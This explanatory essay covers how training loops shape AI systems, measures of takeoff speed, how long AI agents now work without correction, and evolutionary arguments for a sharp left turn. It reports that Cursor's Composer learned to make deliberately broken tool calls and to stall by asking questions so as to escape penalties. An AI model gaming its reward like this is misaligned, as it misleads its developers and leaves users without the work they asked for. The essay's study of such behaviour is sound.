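# How long trained systems stay under outside optimisation before they act on their own, and what this means for the speed of AI takeoff

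## How an outside process shapes a learned system

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), programmers write a procedure that searches for good rules for a program, rather than writing the rules themselves. The search repeatedly changes the program from outside, according to some measure of success. At some point the changes stop or become rare, and the program runs on its own. It plays games, answers questions, carries out plans, and in some cases goes on learning. Similarly, natural selection shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and each brain then learns within a single lifetime, far faster than genomes change.

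Researchers who forecast advanced AI disagree about how much it matters when systems go from being shaped by an outside process to running on their own. Some expect AI's abilities to jump at that point, while others expect them to keep growing steadily.

### Two nested loops

Suppose a programmer wants a program that plays Pac-Man, the arcade game in which a yellow disc eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The program is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. This function, which researchers call the policy, takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs a move. With random weights, it plays very badly.

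Training then repeats a cycle. The policy plays one full game, called an episode, and the points it wins are its score. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase or a small decrease would have improved the score, and shifts the weight slightly in the better direction. The policy plays again with the new weights. After many rounds, the programmer stops training, saves the weights and puts the policy to use. The policy still reacts to every new screen, but its weights are now frozen, so the games it plays no longer change them.

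Training a system to play a game involves two nested loops. In the inner loop, the system sees a screen, makes a move and sees the next screen. In the outer loop, the system plays and receives a score, and gradient descent then edits it. Gradient descent is the outer optimiser, each edit is an outer update, and the play between one edit and the next is the update interval.

Real training is less tidy than this. Deep Q-Network, or DQN, was the first program to reach human level on most of the Atari 2600 console games it tried while learning directly from the pixels. Daley and Amato (2021), in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, describe how it learns. The network estimates, for each possible move, how many points will follow. It makes a fixed number of moves, stores what happened, and then gets one update from a random sample of the stored moves. The update makes this quantity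 smaller:

½ [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]²

Q(s, a) is the estimate for move a on screen s, r is the reward from that move, and s′ is the next screen. The maximum is over the moves a′ possible on that screen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later points count for less. The estimate before a move should equal the points just won plus the discounted best estimate for the next screen. A slightly older copy of the network supplies that second estimate, which keeps the learning stable. One move is enough to calculate the error, so the outer optimiser's update interval can be much shorter than the episode.

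Training a good player takes many of these small corrections. The standard experiment runs for 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. Daley and Amato cut its computing time from 25 hours to 9 on a single graphics card.

Natural selection is also an outer optimiser. It edits the genome, and its score is how well an organism reproduces. Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, describes an outer process that is slow and wasteful but tied to hard facts such as death, and an inner process that is fast and efficient but may be optimising for the wrong thing. The outer process is slow because its signal carries so little information. Gwern compares it to a business whose owner learns only whether it has gone bankrupt, a single yes or no that covers millions or billions of separate decisions. Evolution plays no part in what a living animal does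 from moment to moment. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, makes the same point with a joke about a person who is asked a hard question and wants time to have a few generations of descendants who might answer it.

Unlike the simple Pac-Man policy, which only reacts, a brain changes with experience and can think a plan through before acting on it. The brain is an example of an inner learner, a system that is produced by an outer optimiser and that itself learns or searches while it runs.

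Much of the technical literature uses different terms, taken from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls the outer optimiser the "base optimiser", and a learned system that is itself an optimiser a "mesa-optimiser" (from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta"). To count as an optimiser, a system must search internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because only its designer did any searching. Most organisms don't qualify either. Plants, for example, carry out responses that evolution has already selected. "Mesa-optimiser" is therefore a little narrower than "inner learner", which also covers a system that adjusts its habits without searching for anything.

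Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish two objectives. The outer optimiser uses the base objective to choose among systems, and the learned system uses the mesa-objective to choose among its actions. After training ends, the base objective affects the system's output only through what training has already built in. They offer evolution and the brain as an "evocative analogy", but do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

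Byrnes thinks the analogy matches up the wrong parts. Byrnes instead compares the genome to the code that programmers write to train the Pac-Man player, learning within a lifetime to the training, an adult's way of thinking to the trained player, and evolution to the engineers. If gradient descent is like natural selection, a newly trained model resembles a newborn with a lifetime of learning ahead, but if it is like learning within a lifetime, the model is closer to an adult who has already done most of that learning.

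### The stages of a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and coding agents, goes through the outer loop in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produced by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages.

In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and gives the model its broad knowledge. Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human preferences or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, on answers that can be verified. Training on verifiable answers works almost the same way as the Pac-Man example.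 Each attempt at a problem is an episode, a check scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights.

| Stage | What happens | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns from a very large body of examples | Yes |
| Post-training | Chosen examples and rewards refine its behaviour | Yes |
| System integration | Developers add filters, tools and an interface | No |
| Deployment | People and companies use the model | No |
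| Later updates | Developers fine-tune the model again or connect it to new databases | Only with fine-tuning |

A model with frozen weights can still do a lot. Many current models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and an agent can plan, use tools and keep notes. A model can also use what it has just read in a conversation, but this doesn't change its weights. Learning that lasts after deployment is a separate subject.

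Two products with the same weights can behave differently. *System Card* (2026), which the AI company Anthropic published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable, the version for the general public, blocks certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity that Mythos allows for approved users. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training and, unless it states otherwise, reports test results for the final one. That snapshot's knowledge ends in June 2026. For anything later, the model depends on what its users and tools supply, until Anthropic retrains or replaces it.

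### Takeoff, speed and continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to transforming the world. It differs from timelines, which concern how soon advanced AI will arrive. Someone can expect a long wait and then a very short takeoff, or the reverse.

The best-known scale for takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, but both points are hard to pin down. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, therefore prefers to measure takeoff by its effects in the world. Cotra's measure assumes that AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. It is the number of years of progress,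 at the earlier, human rate, that those fields would then make in one calendar year. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the researcher Tom Davidson instead measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's central estimate was about three years.

All of these measure speed, whereas continuity describes whether progress follows a path that people could have projected from earlier progress or breaks away from it in a jump. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats speed and continuity as independent. Growth can keep accelerating along a predictable curve, which is fast and continuous, or progress can take many years with an unexpected leap in the middle, which is slow and discontinuous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson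 on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander illustrates the fast and continuous case with the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps at the scale of a millimetre but is still very steep.

Writers on the subject often confuse a takeoff's smoothness with its speed. "Slow takeoff" has come to mean a smooth one, and the blogger Raemon complained about this in 2024 in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon argued that in a smooth takeoff, weaker AI systems are already helping to build stronger ones, so it may well take less calendar time than a takeoff in which AI contributes little to AI research until near the end.

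### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that gives "slow takeoff" a definite meaning. A takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first year in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3% growth a year, four years at about 19%, and one year at 100%. The test is therefore whether the world economy passes through an intermediate stage of very rapid growth before its output doubles in a single year.

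Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of world output since prehistory. Two periods seem to count as fast. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, apparently without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though the records for that time are thin. All later growth counts as slow, including the Industrial Revolution, so a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have no precedent in the last 5,000 years.

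A slow takeoff could still be very abrupt for the people living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple model in which AI can fully replace human workers and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much, which raises the total from two units to four. If human output stays level, the total grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years before that. Those four years multiply the total by 1.98, and a little ordinary growth in human output would carry it past 2. The takeoff counts as slow because output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, but annual growth still rises from 2% to 100% in five years. If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, the same model would give a fast takeoff.

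The test also depends on AI's abilities showing up in economic output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of catastrophe from advanced AI, replied to Christiano in 2021 that he expected neither kind of doubling. In his main scenario, growth stays near 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. That would be the sharpest discontinuity possible, and output figures would give no sign of it beforehand. The test works best for comparing forecasts in which AI spreads through the economy as it improves, and is much less useful when a developer's most capable system has not yet reached the market.

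The two loops matter for takeoff because they run at different speeds. While an AI system improves only through outer updates, it progresses only as fast as people can plan, pay for and complete training runs. An inner learner that kept improving while it ran would not be tied to that pace. Humans, for example, built cities and computers with brains that evolution had hardly changed, and some writers expect an abrupt transition in AI for the same reason. So far, nothing similar has happened when a model is released, because its weights are frozen. The outer loop stops, and the model stays as capable as it was the day before. How long does the outer loop shape a system, and does capability jump when it stops?

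## What acting independently means, and how long it takes today

How long a system stays under its outer optimiser depends on what counts as acting on its own. The software in a security camera may recognise faces for ten years without any change to its weights. A coding assistant may get new weights several times a day, yet between those changes it writes, tests and repairs whole programs. The camera software is far more independent if we measure independence by the time between weight changes, but nobody expects face-recognition software to lead to a takeoff.

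### Three kinds of independence

Independence can mean at least three things. A system acts independently if it acts for long stretches between outer updates. It learns independently if it improves in lasting ways without the outer optimiser. It controls the outer loop if it decides how the outer optimiser will change it or its successors, for instance by choosing the training data, the measure of success or the training code.

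An image classifier with frozen weights, like the one in the camera, does nothing but act independently. It will label pictures as long as it has power, but each picture takes a fraction of a second and doesn't affect how the classifier handles the next.

AlphaZero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, became stronger than any human player with almost no independence of any kind. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. But every lasting improvement came from gradient descent, which adjusted the network to predict the results of those games better and to favour the moves chosen by a longer search. If DeepMind had switched gradient descent off halfway through training, AlphaZero's strength would have stayed the same from then on. AlphaZero didn't control the outer loop either. Its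 moves supplied the training data, but engineers wrote the rule that turned games into updates, and the program could not change that rule.

Adult humans act and learn with a great deal of independence. Natural selection makes no changes to a living person, who can keep learning languages, trades and habits for decades. But people have very little control over this outer loop. They only recently learned to edit genes, and they hardly ever edit those of their own descendants. Relatives, employers and courts still correct adults all the time, even though the outer optimiser does not.

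Suppose a company has an agent with frozen weights work on a large program for three weeks. The agent acts independently much more than the camera does, but nothing it learns will last except what it puts in its notes and files. By contrast, a product that its developer retrains every few hours makes lasting improvements, but only because the developer's training system collects the results and edits the weights.

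A system could even have some control of the outer loop and little else. For example, a model with frozen weights might write training code for its successor while engineers check its work every hour. AI companies already use models in this kind of research.

### Four measures

The training phase lasts from the first outer update to the last. For a large language model this usually takes weeks or months, but the end has become harder to identify because developers start using models before they finish training them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an internal model whose training began on 28 August 2026. By 1 September the company was using it to work on famous open problems in mathematics, and on 8 September the company was still training it.

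The update interval can be a few seconds in a large training run or about 25 years for natural selection in humans. For a frozen model that nobody plans to retrain, the interval has no end. Clock time is a poor guide to how much happens in the interval, because some systems run much faster than others and many run as thousands of copies at once.

Counting the system's own steps per outer update avoids this problem. DQN, the Atari player, normally makes four moves between updates. For a language model, the natural step is producing a token (a word or piece of a word), and the count can run into billions. But the count doesn't distinguish a billion tokens spread over a million short conversations, none of which affects the others, from a billion tokens of work on one project, where each result builds on earlier ones.

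How much work a system does between corrections also matters. A correction can change what an agent does without an outer update to its weights, as when a manager tells it to drop a plan or a program rejects its faulty code. Even an agent whose weights are frozen may therefore be corrected every few minutes. Researchers have no standard unit for the work between corrections, and measure it in hours, in tokens or in the time a person would need to do the same work.

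### Optimisation slack

The LessWrong post *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* combines several of these quantities into one called optimisation slack, the room that an inner learning process has before the outer process corrects it. The post proposes it as a way to sort out the debate over the "sharp left turn". The alignment researcher Nate Soares uses that name for a sudden spread of AI capability across many domains, during which earlier efforts to give the AI good goals fail to carry over.

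Animals had enormous slack under evolution, since a brain could take trillions of learning steps for each noisy result that natural selection acted on. A language model that gets a rating on every answer during training is near the other extreme. According to the post, a system that rewrites its own learning process and picks its own data would probably also create immense slack.

Slack describes something real, but the post defines it as a gap in time, in information and in causation, and these do not always occur together. In a game where points are rare, DQN still gets an update every four moves, so the gap in time is tiny. The gap in information is large, because most of those updates contain almost no information about whether it is playing well. There can also be a gap in causation without a long gap in time. A system that rewrites its own learning process controls the outer loop, even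 if somebody inspects it every minute.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* admits that it has no ready way to measure slack. One suggestion is to count the unsupervised computations, such as the steps in a long chain of reasoning, between one rewarded action and the next. Researchers could do this today, and the result would be close to the number of steps per outer update. Another is to measure the causal distance between a training signal and the parts of the system's thinking that the signal changes, but this distance has no agreed unit. The post also proposes an experiment that would train one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then compare how well their good behaviour carries over to a new situation. This would at least show whether slack has the effect that people fear.

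A reader of the post replied that knowing the amount of slack would not settle the debate. Those who doubt the sharp left turn would concede if they thought there was a lot of slack, but they think there is little. Learning that there was little would not change the minds of those who expect it, because they care about whether humanity can and will use whatever slack there is. This seems right, and it suggests treating the size of the gap separately from what the system does during it, since the camera has an unlimited gap and does nothing new with it.

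### Retraining from live use

Slack also doesn't measure whether the corrections are any good. The fastest retraining in commercial use, that of Cursor's coding agent Composer, shows why this matters. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train the agent on the reactions of real users. Cursor puts one version of the model into use and collects billions of tokens of its interactions. It turns users' responses, such as keeping an edit or sending a dissatisfied reply, into rewards, and uses these to calculate how to adjust all the weights. The new version replaces the old one only after passing a set of tests that check whether it has unexpectedly got worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

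Cursor has reason to update its model quickly, because this kind of training works best with data from the version being updated. Older data raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The signal is also noisy, so each update needs a very large batch. In a trial comparing versions of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

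An earlier Cursor model, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit. In 2025 Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

These intervals are short in clock time, but Composer uses billions of tokens in each one. Agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in an 11-day run that used about six billion tokens, so a five-hour interval in a popular product can be comparable, in tokens, to an 11-day research project. However, Composer's tokens come from many separate sessions, most of them short, which do not build on each other.

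Frequent updates did not prevent Composer from learning bad habits either. At first, Cursor discarded training examples that contained invalid tool calls, such as a garbled request to read a file. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples carried no penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since it was not penalised for code it had not written. This would have sharply reduced the number of edits it made, but engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward. Composer had learned both habits from the outer optimiser's updates, and more frequent updates would have taught them sooner.

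The interval will probably grow as agents take on longer jobs. Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

### How long a task can be

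The best-known figures on how much an AI system can do by itself come from METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It doesn't measure how long the model runs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Most of the tasks involve software or machine-learning research, and each has a human completion time, which METR has measured or estimated. The model attempts all of them. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It can be written as:

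P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the human time for the task, k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If k were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% chance of success on three-hour tasks.

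METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, has a time horizon of about twelve hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR is running out of hard tasks. The curve's midpoint depends on where a model begins to fail, and in January METR (2026) noted that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. When a model passes nearly everything, one more success or failure on a long task can change its estimated horizon by many hours.

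In March, METR (2026) listed the main sources of error. Only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. Tasks of the same length also differ in subject and messiness, so the estimate depends on which kinds happen to be common at each length. This alone often makes it uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The choice of a logistic curve adds to the uncertainty. METR now warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic and other companies have released much stronger models since Opus 4.6, and these tasks are too short to show how much longer those models' horizons are.

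A 12-hour horizon means that a system has even odds of completing, with no correction from anyone, a task that would take a person 12 hours. People often mistake this for 12 hours of unsupervised running, but the running time can be much shorter or longer. A model might take 20 minutes over something that would take an engineer all day, or it could run for a week on a slow search that a person would finish in an hour with a better idea.

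### Runs that last for days

Some recent projects have gone far beyond any of METR's tasks. Several of them formalised mathematical proofs, which means rewriting them in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. In August 2026 a team of dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. People had expected this to take years, but it took 11 days and, according to Anthropic, about six billion output tokens.

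People gave little direction during the run. The mathematical input came from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, who sent occasional instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics, and their only Lean code was the one-line statement of the theorem.

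The agents received far more correction than this suggests, mostly from software and each other. Lean rejected any proof with a faulty step. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones. On the last morning, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma, but before anyone tried to prove it, a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. This checking helps explain how the run could last so much longer than any single agent's time horizon. In METR's tests, a mistake partway through a task can ruin the result, whereas most mistakes in the Fermat run set the work back a few hours.

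The same timeline shows how much human time and running time can differ. On the tenth day, one agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that another had expected to take weeks.

Good record-keeping mattered as much as checking. In the first attempts, the agents did well for a while, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can always see what is ready to work on. So how long the agents could work without help depended on their tools as well as the model.

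*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports a repeat of the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher steering. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which shared files and an ordinary database. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the first run's tokens, and the proof was a seventh as long. But the agents had a lot of help at the start: a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. During the run, the only messages to the lead were 19 automatic reminders of the time left, with some encouragement.

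Nobody directed the mathematics in this second run, but software supervised the agents closely. A classifier checked every command and file change before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. The agents finished the whole proof before anyone corrected their mathematics, but software could stop them at each command.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, in early September, was larger in scale and involved more human direction. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the agents proved that a flow that starts smooth, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI says the winning group had around 10,000 agents and took about 88 hours, plus another 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof. The agents used about 130 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as in the first Fermat run, in a third of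 the time. If all 10,000 had worked from start to finish, they would have done about a century of agent time.

OpenAI's staff intervened in this effort several times. They gave separate groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. They also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of them, on the related Euler equations, in about 50 hours. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler result. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the solution had this guidance, and OpenAI doesn't say when the staff intervened, so 88 hours is only an upper limit on how long the group worked without new direction.

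OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available in the middle of the project. This outer update changed the agents' weights, and they carried on from the messages and partial results they already had.

The longest of these projects in calendar time is the formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages. The company Axiom Math finished its version in October after 24 days, in about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes engineers and mathematicians directing dozens of agents throughout. The work turned up 34 notable departures from the published record that had to be resolved.

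Axiom later gave its agents more freedom. For the Stacks Project, a reference work in algebraic geometry of about 7,650 pages, the team set up only a partial hierarchy. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom told Mehta that the agents found their own tasks and worked out what they could do in parallel.

Software projects have reached similar lengths. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* describes an experiment in which one engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days without a break. The system starts up on a laptop and has its own kernel, drivers, file storage and windows.

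### What the figures bear on

| Case | Length | Output | Changes to the weights | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Tab, 2025 (Cursor) | 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle | Suggested edits | One update per cycle | Staff run the training |
| Cursor's Composer, 2026 (Jackson and colleagues) | About 5 hours per cycle | Billions of tokens | One update per cycle | Staff set the rewards; users direct each task |
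| Claude Opus 4.6 in METR's tests, 2026 | About 12 hours of human work | One task at a time | None | None during a task |
| Fermat, second run, 2026 (Martin and colleagues) | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion tokens | None reported | Statements and lemmas supplied; no steering |
| Navier–Stokes, 2026 (OpenAI) | About 88 hours | About 130 billion tokens | A further-trained model replaced the first | Staff chose targets and passed on results |
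| Operating system, 2026 (Punto Informatico) | 8 days | A working prototype | None reported | One engineer set the task |
| Fermat, first run, 2026 (Anthropic) | 11 days | About 6 billion tokens | None reported | Occasional advice on priorities |
| Simple groups, 2026 (Axiom) | 24 days | 43.1 million lines of Lean | None reported | Staff directed the agents |

The multi-day runs are evidence about independent action, but their length in days is a weak guide even to that, because people directed the 24-day project while the 28.7-hour one ran without steering. Adding agents can also shorten a run without reducing the work in it. METR's horizon also concerns independent action, but it measures task size, not elapsed time or the number of updates.

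Cursor's figures measure the update interval, not independent learning. Outer optimisation continues after Composer's release, and Composer gets better because Cursor retrains it. In none of the cases does a system control the outer loop. Composer came closest when its broken tool calls kept bad results out of its own training data, but it was exploiting a rule that Cursor had written and soon changed. At OpenAI, people decided when to train the model further and when to switch the agents to the new version.

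Independent learning is harder to rule out in the Fermat run, because the answer depends on whether the shared library counts as part of the system. Anthropic reports no new training during the run, so a Claude agent without access to the project's files would have had no more knowledge on the last day than on the first. But the library grew to 29,511 theorems, and any agent could build on them. The agent that finished a "weeks" job in two hours and sixteen minutes attributed its speed mostly to a proof it had written earlier in the run, which already contained the hard part. If the library is part of the system, the system accumulated lasting knowledge for 11 days without an outer update. Some of that knowledge carried over to the second team, which started from 47 of the first team's lemmas and finished in about a ninth of the time, though it also had a newer model and many more agents.

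## The argument from human evolution to an abrupt transition

In the last ten thousand years, people went from stone tools to spacecraft while their brains hardly changed. Some writers expect something similar in AI. They think training will at some point produce a system that gains abilities through its own learning and reasoning much faster than it could through further training.

Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

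1. A slow outer optimiser, natural selection, shaped the brains of hominids (here, humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees).
2. Modest changes to those brains led, within a short evolutionary time, to an enormous rise in what hominids could do.
3. This rise shows something general: a good enough inner learner gains abilities faster than the optimiser that made it can supply them.
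4. Gradient descent can produce such a learner too.

If all four hold, AI's abilities may jump within the weeks or months of a training run rather than climb over many generations of models. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, summarises the argument in nearly the same way but rejects it, largely because of culture's role in the human case.

### Yudkowsky's and Soares's versions

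In November 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were debating whether one AI project could quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* argued that one could, using an imaginary dialogue between a Skeptic and a Believer. The two have long studied evolution and wonder what will come of the first hominids.

The Skeptic argues that complex designs have always taken millions of years, and that brains have so far produced only hand axes, which are trivial compared with a dividing cell. The Skeptic adds that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominids, so they should be able to do anything hominids can do, 95% as well. The Believer suspects that chimpanzees will fall far behind because the returns on brain complexity might be discontinuous, but can only guess at the cause. Learning might compound during childhood. Slightly better abstraction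 might let a mind skip much more of a search. Or thinking might have a threshold, so that adding one missing component greatly increases what a mind can do.

The Believer's boldest forecast is that in a billion years, brains will take only ten years to design a machine with a thousand parts. Engineers passed that mark long ago, and the joke is a fair warning against assuming that a new process will move at the pace of an old one. But the dialogue doesn't settle which guess is right, a threshold or compounding growth. AI developers might cross a threshold without warning, whereas they could probably see compounding growth coming.

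A day later Yudkowsky suggested a cascade instead. Modelling other minds may have improved self-modelling, which supported language, which led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit others. He admitted that the fossil record doesn't show the order of events. The 95% figure doesn't help much either, because it is at the low end of the usual estimates, which reach almost 99% if they ignore inserted and deleted stretches of DNA, and because a few genes can have large effects on how a brain develops.

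Hanson replied that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is so wide partly because useful genes can't cross between species. Among humans, innovations spread by imitation and communication, so whoever has one first gains a smaller lead. Hanson asked what would stop AI innovations from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that a human can't install an improved brain algorithm, but Hanson asked why other AI systems couldn't. This objection concerns how far one AI gets ahead of another, so even if it is right, all of them could still improve abruptly at the same time.

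In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that if intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, each step in brain evolution would have taken far longer than the one before. He put the step from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid with a small brain, to *Homo erectus* at 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* at 1.8 million. Fossil dates now suggest a little over two million years for the first step, but still show no sign of a tenfold slowdown. He concluded that steady selection had produced steady or slightly rising gains in intelligence, and that a mind able to improve itself would, with the same returns, improve at a growing speed.

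In the 2013 version, intelligence itself may have grown quite evenly, while the increase in what hominids could do with it looks sudden. The dialogue makes a slightly different claim, that a small change in the brain has an outsized effect.

The best-known recent version of the argument is in Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects that some team will train an AI that begins to work well far outside its training, and that masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its greatest feats. He points out that humans reached the Moon without generations of selection against bad rocket engineers. He considers natural selection the only real example we have of a process that developed intelligence, and says it produced a sharp kink in measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

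In Soares's version of the argument, an AI's capability can jump without the AI redesigning itself, as humans surpassed other animals with little understanding of their own brains or control over them. He expects the jump because training on many different tasks teaches the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system trained far enough will develop a way of thinking that works almost everywhere. He also expects the system's good behaviour to fail at that point, though capability could jump whether or not trained goals survive.

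### How much the brain changed

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times the estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky says human brains are around four times as large as chimpanzee brains, which is slightly high, since most volume measurements give a ratio between three and four. Any of these ratios is small for a change that took millions of years. But neuron count is a poor guide to ability, because an African elephant has about 250 billion neurons.

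Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and human brains comes from better algorithms (ways of processing information and learning) rather than greater size. The size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

We can still infer something about those algorithms from the growth in brain size. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking brought little extra benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go elsewhere, for instance to the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting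 becomes more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. Yudkowsky concedes that this argument shows only the direction of the effect and gives almost no numbers. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so there was probably no strong selection for size in recent times.

The mathematics of selection limits how many changes there can have been. Suppose a mutation multiplies its carriers' average number of offspring by 1 + s, in a population of N. For small s, the standard approximations are:

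chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

generations needed ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has only a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, and takes about 875 generations if it does. At 25 years per generation, five million years is about 200,000 generations, enough for around 230 such changes in a row. Many more could spread at the same time, but a mutation that helps only alongside another can't spread until the other is common. Yudkowsky uses this limit to explain why human brains look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, even if selection on hominid brains was very intense.

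Selection on hominid brains may have been very intense. The more hominids did with their brains, the more their competition with each other depended on brains. Yudkowsky considers what would follow if the pressure had become a thousand times as great as before. The human mind could then differ from a chimpanzee's by much more than the few million years suggest, even if each unit of selection brought only an ordinary gain. This possibility weakens the second premise, because the argument gets its force from the contrast between a modest cause and an enormous effect, and a huge amount of selection in a short time is not a modest cause.

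The effect also came late. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time humans could not fly. On the measures Soares chose, the kink falls within the last few centuries, more than ten thousand generations after our species appeared. That is quick for evolution, but it hardly looks like the immediate result of a change in the brain. Those measures also describe whole societies that have inherited a long accumulation of knowledge, not what one person's brain can do.

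### What evolution was selecting for

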